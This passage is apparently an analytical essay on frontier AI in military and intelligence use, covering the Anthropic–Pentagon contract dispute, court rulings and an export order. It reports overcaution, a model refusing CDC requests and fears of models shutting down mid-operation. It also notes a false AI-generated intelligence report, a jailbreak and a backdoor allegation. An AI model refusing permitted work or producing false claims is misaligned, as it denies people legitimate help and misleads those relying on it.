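He doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough protection. Powerful AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy might also take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, without giving it a clear moment to retaliate.

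These fears are about a future system that Amodei compares to 50 million geniuses in a data centre. The models of 2026 are nowhere near that capable, so the argument for giving them to the military is more modest. They can find flaws and sort through intelligence faster than people can, and a military without them would be worse at both.

It is less clear that these models deter anyone. A government can deter an attack by threatening to hit back or by making the attack likely to fail. Nuclear weapons deter by threat, so other governments have to know they exist. Hacking tools make poor threats because a government that reveals one also shows its target what to patch. If the NSA uses Mythos to break into foreign networks, it may learn a great deal, but it probably won't deter anyone from attacking. Defensive use can deter by making attacks fail, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that somebody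 has already fixed.

### The case against

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, including with the weapons that terrorists most want. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own chemists, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. In 2013 the Syrian government's sarin attack on Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and the US government put the death toll at more than 1,400.

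Amodei, who heads the company that withheld Mythos Preview from the public, thinks people should worry about large, established actors using AI to seize power, probably substantially more than about small groups using it to cause destruction. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and puts AI companies lower on the list. The third premise therefore has to depend on what restrains a particular government, rather than on governments in general being safe owners of a dangerous tool.

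Governments also lose exploits to thieves, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. A model that writes exploits in quantity would give the agency many more to lose. Even if Mythos itself never left Anthropic's servers, the NSA would still have the attacks the model wrote for it.

Sometimes an army does harm because the model is wrong. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, takes this account from CNN and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required several more disasters, but forcibly boarding a ship that belongs to a nuclear power is dangerous even without them.

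Military use may also speed up the rivalry that is supposed to justify it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reviews the Pentagon's AI projects, including "Swarm Forge" and "Ender's Foundry", and concludes that the US military is determined to develop weapons at the pace of Silicon Valley. Chinese generals who read it will probably seek more funding. US officials answered calls to slow down AI development by asking "What about China?" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that some analysts fear the race could take humanity "off a cliff".

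Some evidence suggests that an American lead could have the opposite effect. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that China won't discuss nuclear arms control but seems more interested in talks about AI, because it sees a gap that may favour the United States. If he is right, military use of leading models may help persuade China to negotiate. But a six-month lead leaves little time for negotiations, and the weaker side has good reason to talk while it catches up.

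### If a Chinese developer reasons the same way

Suppose a Chinese company builds a model as good as Mythos and keeps it from the public. Its executives then read that American engineers are helping the NSA use Mythos against Chinese networks. They can accept the first premise, and the news report gives them the second. They also believe that their government is lawful and good at keeping secrets, so they conclude they should supply their model to the Chinese military.

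An American who defends Anthropic's work with the NSA can reply that people should help defend their own country. Many people believe this, but it applies equally to a Chinese engineer. The American can also reply that democracies deserve more trust because voters can remove their leaders, courts can overrule them and journalists can expose them.

The appeal to democracy rests on a real difference between the United States and China. Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands and took the government to court, and newspapers reported what the NSA was doing. A Chinese company would have a much harder time doing the same, and a 2017 law requires organisations in China to support the state's intelligence work. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act narrows the difference, but Anthropic could fight that threat in public. The third premise is therefore weaker when a Chinese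 developer makes the argument.

But a democratic government answers mainly to its own citizens. A patient in Tehran whose hospital loses power in an American cyberattack can't vote against the government responsible, as Americans can when their government spies on them. The NSA mostly targets foreigners, and it works in secret, so voters can't judge most of what it does. Democracy therefore gives people the least protection from the kind of operation for which the agency was reportedly testing Mythos.

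The appeal to democracy also makes the permission to supply a military conditional. Amodei admits that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that stop their armies and spies from turning on their own people. A developer that supplies a government because it is accountable has to be ready to stop if that government is no longer accountable. By the same reasoning, the developer could supply Germany or Japan as readily as the United States, so the argument does not single out the developer's own military.

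Even if the American developer is right about all this, the Chinese developer won't be persuaded. Both sides will arm, each citing the other as its reason. Even when an argument is sound for one side, both can end up in more danger than if neither had acted on it. That is a reason to look for agreements that don't require either side to accept the other's view of its government.

### Does the maker share responsibility?

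In his statement, Amodei says Anthropic understands that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". That is right about who has authority, but it doesn't mean a company bears no responsibility for what the military does with its product.

John Forge, the philosopher who thinks scientists must consider where their work may lead, argues in *Designed to Kill* (2012) that weapons research is morally wrong and can't be justified. In his view, a weapon is a means of harming people, so anyone who provides one needs a good reason. A designer may have such a reason at the time, but the design outlasts the war it was meant for, and nobody can know who will use it next. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he designed his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, but it went on to arm guerrillas, child soldiers and criminals all over the world.

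The obvious reply to Forge is that some wars are just, and if a country may defend itself by force, somebody must be allowed to make its weapons. Forge's conclusion seems too strong, because it would condemn the engineers who designed British fighter planes before the German air force attacked in 1940. Another philosopher, Kenneth Kemp, took nearly the opposite view to Forge in his essay *Conducting Scientific Research for the Military as a Civic Duty*.

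His point about designs outlasting their purpose is still a good one, but it applies unevenly to AI. A company can withdraw a hosted model, so it has more control than Kalashnikov did over who uses its product next. It can't take back the exploits the model has already written, or what its engineers have taught an agency about finding more. If the company hands over the weights, it has no more control over who uses the model next than Kalashnikov had over his rifle.

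The maker's responsibility also depends on how closely it was involved. Nobody designed Mythos as a weapon, and a company that sells the army the same general-purpose model it sells everyone else is in much the same position as one that sells it trucks. Engineers who adapt a model to get into Iranian networks are doing something closer to weapons research. If they helped choose a target or run an operation, they would be participants, which is why it matters so much that this part of the Financial Times report is unconfirmed. Anthropic could reasonably decide to supply the NSA anyway, but it would then share responsibility for the results with the agency.

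### Which military uses does the argument support?

"Military use" covers everything from patching a payroll system to choosing whom to kill. The argument supports some of these uses much better than others:

| Use | Does a rival's AI make it more necessary? | Who suffers if it goes wrong? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending networks | Yes | Mostly the network's owner | Strong |
| Analysing foreign intelligence | To some extent | People wrongly taken for a threat | Fairly strong, if people check the results |
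| Breaking into foreign networks | To some extent | Foreign civilians and others who use the same software | Moderate for spying, weaker for sabotage |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Perhaps in future | Civilians and the army's own troops | Weak for current models |
| Mass surveillance at home | No | The government's own citizens | None |

**Defending networks** fits the argument best because it addresses the danger directly. If Mythos can find a way into a classified system, a foreign model may soon find it too, but the owner can fix the hole first. It is also the use least connected to the armed forces. In April, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview while the NSA did. A government that wanted the model mainly for defence would have made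 sure both had it.

Intelligence analysis mostly doesn't need a withheld model. An ordinary model can translate intercepted messages or summarise a thousand reports, so a developer can supply it on much the same terms as it would to an insurance company. The difficulty is that analysis can turn into targeting.

Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in the January raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine also describes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly used AI to draw up huge lists of targets for a person to approve. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, told the magazine that such a system has in effect automated the targeting, even though a person still gives the order. A developer should ask how long that person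 has to examine each name, because someone with a few seconds per target is only approving the model's judgement.

Offensive cyber operations include both spying, such as copying a general's emails, and sabotage, such as shutting down a power station. Spying can prevent a war by showing that a feared attack isn't coming. Sabotage can kill people in hospitals and can spread well beyond its target, as the NotPetya malware did. There is a reasonable case for supplying a model for spying, provided that the agency reports software flaws that leave everyone exposed. To supply one for sabotage, a developer would need to know much more about the targets than an intelligence agency is likely to tell it.

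Amodei accepts that **fully autonomous weapons**, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, may one day be critical for national defence, and in his statement he praises the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine. His objection is that today's leading models aren't reliable enough. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but the Pentagon did not accept.

In his essay, Amodei raises a problem that better reliability would not solve. An army needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. A handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Under the third premise, a government can be trusted because other people can restrain it, but these weapons would replace some of those people.

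For **mass surveillance at home**, the second premise fails completely, because China's ability to watch its own citizens gives the American government no reason to watch Americans. The third premise also fails, because a government that can identify everyone who disagrees with it is harder to hold to account. Amodei would use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies "more like our autocratic adversaries", and he thinks mass surveillance at home clearly would.

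It is harder to say where such surveillance begins. Amodei points out that the US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". This uncertainty is a good reason to define such surveillance more carefully, but foreign danger still doesn't justify a government in crossing the boundary.

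### Should anyone have the ability?

The argument for supplying the military assumes that somebody will have the dangerous ability. But the treaties on biological and chemical weapons are meant to keep those weapons from everyone, including armies. A developer that removes knowledge of such weapons from the public version of its model therefore has no reason to restore it for an army, except for protective research.

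A similar ban on models that can hack would be hopeless now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Governments could still agree not to use such models in certain ways, such as against hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. They would have trouble checking that others kept the agreement, but they could at least tell when someone had attacked a hospital.

The United States and China have begun with the narrower idea that people should stay in charge. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis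 communications. That channel might help if a model raised another false alarm about a ship.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

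The broader promise would require a person to approve a drone's attack on a single truck, while the narrower one would let the drone attack without approval unless someone counted the attack as major.

China gave a vaguer account, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how human control would work in practice.

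The agreement is still worth having. It doesn't require either country to trust the other's political system, and both have an interest in preventing a war that neither chose. But it wouldn't limit the NSA's reported work with Mythos, because a person can start an AI agent and leave it to search a foreign network for hours.

It also would not have stopped the preparations to intercept the Chinese ship. A human analyst asked for that report, and human officers acted on it. They needed a rule requiring someone to confirm a model's claim with an independent source before any forces move, and neither government has announced one.

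## Who should decide how the model is used, the developer or the government?

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two terms of their contract. Many people who sided with the Pentagon made arguments that went well beyond the contract. Some argued that no private company should be allowed to restrict what an army does with a product it has bought. Others thought AI was becoming too powerful for a private company to control.

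### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Its terms of use were looser than the public version's and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke these terms.

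At first the limits didn't worry the Pentagon. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract the department uses to buy AI.

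The phrase covers only what the law already allows, but that includes a lot of surveillance that used to be impractical. Dwarkesh Patel points out that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they have shared with a bank or a phone company, and that no agency has had enough staff to go through it all. He estimates that a cheap model could process a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year.

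Agencies also interpret the law for themselves, sometimes in secret. A 2001 law let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. Patel recalls that the NSA took this to cover every phone record in the country, reasoning that some might matter one day.

### The refusal and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use.

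Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other implied that Claude was essential to national security.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose computers it depends on. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which Jack Clark had held up as a model of cooperation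 between AI companies and the state, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The government later took a much narrower position in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers. It also said the designation didn't stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid this separately. It would be strange for the designation to allow that use if officials believed Anthropic might sabotage its product.

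### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The federal court in San Francisco considered a defence purchasing law that Congress passed because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

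The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Claude could contain hidden backdoors and that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped relying on the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

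Michael's own emails made the claim of danger harder to believe. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Lin also asked why a government that feared sabotage would be discussing work with Mythos.

Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier, but she blocked the punishment that went beyond that choice, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The second designation was still in force, however, and in early September Michael said publicly that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

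That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic could challenge it only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

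Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. The majority didn't doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

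Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" and couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on a classified system. The majority accepted that this might be true of the current model but said the Pentagon would need newer ones, which Anthropic shapes through training. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

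This worry has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal like that would be much more serious in a war. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it. Every other AI company also trains its own models, so if training the next version is enough to make a supplier dangerous, OpenAI is dangerous too. Anthropic differed from the other companies because it had refused a contract term.

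In her dissent, Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under a broader reading, any company willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes would become a security threat, and whoever replaces Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being blacklisted. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

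Henderson's reading is better. A buyer can read a published restriction before signing and walk away, but can't bargain over a backdoor they don't know about. A law that treats published restrictions and hidden backdoors alike lets officials use a security power to win an ordinary commercial dispute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

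The two courts disagreed less about the definition of a supply chain risk than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law she applied. They did disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential.

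On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors that have shown no hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the required notice and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
- The ruling gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive.
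- Hegseth's public attacks on Anthropic's "ideology" are evidence of retaliation.

Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

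### Would any state tolerate it?

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that the law is beside the point, because international law matters only when somebody has the power to enforce it. He says this is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, he argues, a company that controls it and sets terms for the US military is building a rival centre of power. He thinks either Anthropic will accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about its models' use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

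The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) replies that Thompson treats a prediction as a recommendation. Powerful governments do often crush people who defy them. That may be a good reason for a company to be careful, but it doesn't make it right for them to do so. Similarly, a gang that demands money from a shopkeeper is committing a crime, even if the shopkeeper may be unwise to refuse.

Wiblin also doubts that Thompson's argument explains what the government did. If officials had just realised that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would worry about the whole industry. They would try to keep the designs from leaking to China, ask Congress for new powers and keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, the government punished one company and signed a contract with its rival OpenAI, whose models would be just as dangerous on this theory.

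By August the administration seemed to be considering wider rules for open-weight models, so it may have been coming to share the concern Thompson describes, but that can't explain what it did in February.

Wiblin's defence of Anthropic's strategy has held up less well. In March he thought the company would probably win in court and set a precedent protecting the rest of the industry. It won in San Francisco, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling set a precedent that weakens every contractor's position. Thompson could fairly cite that ruling as evidence for his own prediction.

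### The monopoly on force

Noah Smith shares Thompson's conclusion but starts from what a state is. In Noahpinion he argues that a government that can't defeat a private army can no longer make laws or protect anyone. The owner of a single nuclear bomb couldn't defeat the US military, but nobody could stop them from destroying a city. If Anthropic built an obedient superintelligence, Smith thinks Amodei would in effect be "Emperor of Earth", and if several companies built one, they would be warlords. He says AI companies must therefore either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it.

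A third option, which most arms makers already accept, is for a company to obey the law, pay its taxes, and leave the use of force to the state, but still decline to sell something. This is consistent because refusing to sell isn't a use of force. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor. Smith would be right to worry about a company that instead sent its AI agents to break into the Pentagon.

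The Pentagon's demand also wouldn't have solved the problem Smith raised. If Anthropic had agreed to allow any lawful use, it would still have owned Claude, trained the next version and kept whatever power came with it. Someone who fears a private superintelligence should want limits on who may build one and how they must guard it, and a clause about autonomous weapons in a purchasing contract has very little to do with those limits.

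The investor Erik Torenberg has made a similar comparison to an imagined private company that makes atomic bombs. Most people would feel that such a company shouldn't tell the government how to use them, but mainly because a private company would have bombs at all, which Congress made a crime in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Pentagon spent months exchanging draft contracts with Anthropic, which a government wouldn't do with an illegal bomb maker, and the NSA was soon using Mythos. The government was therefore behaving like a customer that wanted a better deal.

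The imagined bomb maker also has no competitors, whereas Patel points out that the Pentagon could have signed a contract with another AI company. He had heard the comparison with private bombs before from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said that letting a start-up develop superintelligence was like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Patel agrees that private companies are poorly suited to the job, but he thinks nobody is qualified and sees no reason to believe the Pentagon or the White House would be better.

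Patel admits that his argument about competitors also weakens his own side, because if other companies can replace Anthropic, its refusal can't stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance. He expects that even if the three leading developers all refused, other suppliers would have models as good as today's within about a year, and one of them would be willing to help. He thinks a refusal can set an example and delay such surveillance, but that only laws and political norms can prevent it permanently.

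### Elected leaders or executives

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes a more principled argument against Anthropic. He asks, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" In a passage that Thompson quotes, he says that even a reasonable-sounding limit requires political judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive. For example, an aircraft carrier waiting off a hostile country's coast might be defending itself or preparing to attack. Luckey doesn't want billionaires to settle such questions for a country whose voters can remove their leaders.

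Wiblin thinks "believing in democracy" can mean two different things here. He agrees that voters should choose who commands the armed forces, but not that everyone must therefore do whatever those commanders want. He says people in a democracy can refuse work they think is wrong, and associates having no such choice with China and North Korea. Patel likewise denies that winning an election entitles a leader to other people's help in spying on citizens.

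Two elected administrations, Biden's and Trump's, had accepted Anthropic's limits before the Pentagon changed its mind, as Dean Ball noted. The demand that the military be allowed any lawful use of the model came from a memo by an appointed official, and Congress had passed no law requiring it. Wiblin cites a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll doesn't settle who should decide, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic was defying the public.

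Luckey is right that somebody has to interpret the limits, and that doing so in the middle of an operation could be dangerous. An officer facing incoming missiles shouldn't have to wait for a company executive's approval. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception.

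Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role in operations, and Wiblin says the contract didn't let it cut the military off suddenly. He adds that the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI a month later. So careful drafting could probably solve the problem Luckey described. A contract could define the forbidden uses in advance, leave the armed forces to apply the definitions during an operation, and send any disagreement to an independent official afterwards. If the company still objected, it could end the contract after giving the Pentagon enough notice to find a replacement.

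Thompson and Patel disagree about almost everything else in this dispute, but both want new laws on surveillance. Thompson is deeply uneasy about what AI makes possible, but doesn't want an unelected executive to decide how the government may use AI. Congress could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, no matter who supplies the model. Such a law would bind every agency, and a later secretary couldn't bargain it away. Until Congress acts, a company's limits are a poor substitute for a law, but better than nothing.

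### Refusing, setting terms and being punished

Much of the argument about Anthropic mixed up three things: refusing to sell, offering to sell on certain terms, and what the government may do to a company that does either. Someone can think Anthropic's terms were unwise, as Ball does, and still object to the designation.

| What a company does | A reasonable response | A response that goes too far |
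|---|---|---|
| Declines to sell | Buy from a competitor | Cutting the company off from its other customers |
| Offers to sell with limits | Accept, bargain or refuse | Calling the company a security threat for asking |
| Sabotages a system | Exclude it after showing the evidence | Excluding every company with similar technology |
| Criticises the government | Answer the criticism | Any penalty |

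Patel imagines the same dispute with the political sides reversed. A future Democratic administration is negotiating with Elon Musk for access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, and Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides that the military is using it in a war Congress hasn't authorised. Patel thinks the military should turn that offer down. But few people who cheered the action against Anthropic would want a Democratic defence secretary to forbid every military contractor from dealing with Musk's companies. One of Smith's readers similarly warned that a later administration could use this power against SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril.

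The right to refuse a sale has limits. In a war, a government may need something that only one company can make, and the Defense Production Act exists partly for such cases. Forcing a company to supply a model could be justified if the need were urgent, no other supplier would do, a court could review the order and the government paid a fair price. The Pentagon didn't meet the second condition in February, because Hegseth told Amodei he had many suppliers to choose from. The government would have had a stronger case for demanding Mythos Preview in April, before OpenAI had a comparable model, but the NSA got it without compelling anyone.

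Taking over the whole company would need much more justification, because ownership includes control over training. Patel thinks it would be very dangerous for a government to decide what values AI models should have. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and broke protocol by not reporting it. A military may reasonably want models that don't improvise. But if a government owned the leading developer and trained every model to obey, no model would break protocol as Petrov did, and there would be no outside company to object.

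### The export order on Fable 5

The dispute over military terms affected the public only indirectly, but the export order of 12 June cut off foreign nationals from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was already on public sale. Reports linked the order to a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the government's position by citing Anthropic's own statements about how dangerous its models were.

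Sacks had a point. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so it could hardly be surprised if officials took seriously a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on one.

Anthropic's warnings had always been about access without adequate safeguards, and since every model can be jailbroken, one successful jailbreak doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate. Officials needed to know how reliably the method worked, how much it helped an attacker, and whether the attacker could have got the same help from a model already on sale. If the answers showed a serious new danger, an emergency order might have been justified whatever Anthropic had said about its models.

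The order was also a poor response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works for a Chinese hacker works equally well for an American one. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense if the worry is a rival state, but a foreign intelligence service can buy an account in somebody else's name. The order also cut off many people nobody was worried about, such as a German engineer checking a hospital's software. Even some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to fix the weakness, or to switch off the affected abilities for everyone until it did.

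The government later lifted the controls, and by November a newer version of Fable was on general sale. The interruption was short, but it showed how easily a developer's language can be used against its customers. Anthropic had described a specific danger and proposed specific safeguards against it. Summarising that as "a weapon" leaves out the safeguards and makes export controls seem like the natural response.

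### Does asking for rules mean accepting any order?

Some critics think Anthropic's complaints are hypocritical because it has asked for government oversight for years. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has also called for oversight, answers that nobody ever wanted simply "more" control. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to reopen them.

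Amodei later made a specific request of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

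None of this would give the Pentagon a right to buy a model on whatever terms it liked. According to Patel, Anthropic has written that the right comparison for regulating the most advanced AI may be nuclear energy or finance. A nuclear regulator can shut down an unsafe reactor, but it doesn't make the owner sell electricity to the army on the army's terms.

Patel still thinks Anthropic is naive. He worries more about what officials would do with the powers the company wants to give them than about hypocrisy. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough to mean whatever a government wants. It could call a model manipulative for criticising its tariffs, or say that a model trained to refuse illegal orders poses an "autonomy risk". The Pentagon had already threatened to use two laws against Anthropic, one meant to keep out Chinese hardware and one that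 Congress passed during the Korean War. He asks why anyone would give the same officials a law designed for AI.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes his worry more convincing. Congress ended a list of hostile acts with "or otherwise manipulate", and eight years later two judges applied that phrase to a company that had openly refused a contract term. A future official with the power to block "risky" training could similarly decide that a model which won't help with mass surveillance is a risk, and stop its developer from training another.

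That is a reason to draft such a law carefully, not a reason to have no law. The law could list the harms that count, such as help with making a virus or attacking a power grid, and state that a developer's opinions and terms of sale do not count. It could apply the same tests to every leading developer, require the government to give its evidence to a court within days, and make each order expire unless officials renewed it. A secretary would then have struggled to use it against a single company three days after an argument. A determined government will abuse any law, as Patel might answer, but the government punished Anthropic without a law on AI, so leaving AI unregulated didn't protect the company either.

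Asking for rules commits Anthropic to following them too. If outside evaluators found that its next model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and the government lawfully blocked the model, the company would have to comply even if it thought the evaluators were wrong. It could appeal and publish its reasons, but it couldn't trust its own judgement over theirs and release the model anyway, because it has asked the government to stop its competitors from doing the same.
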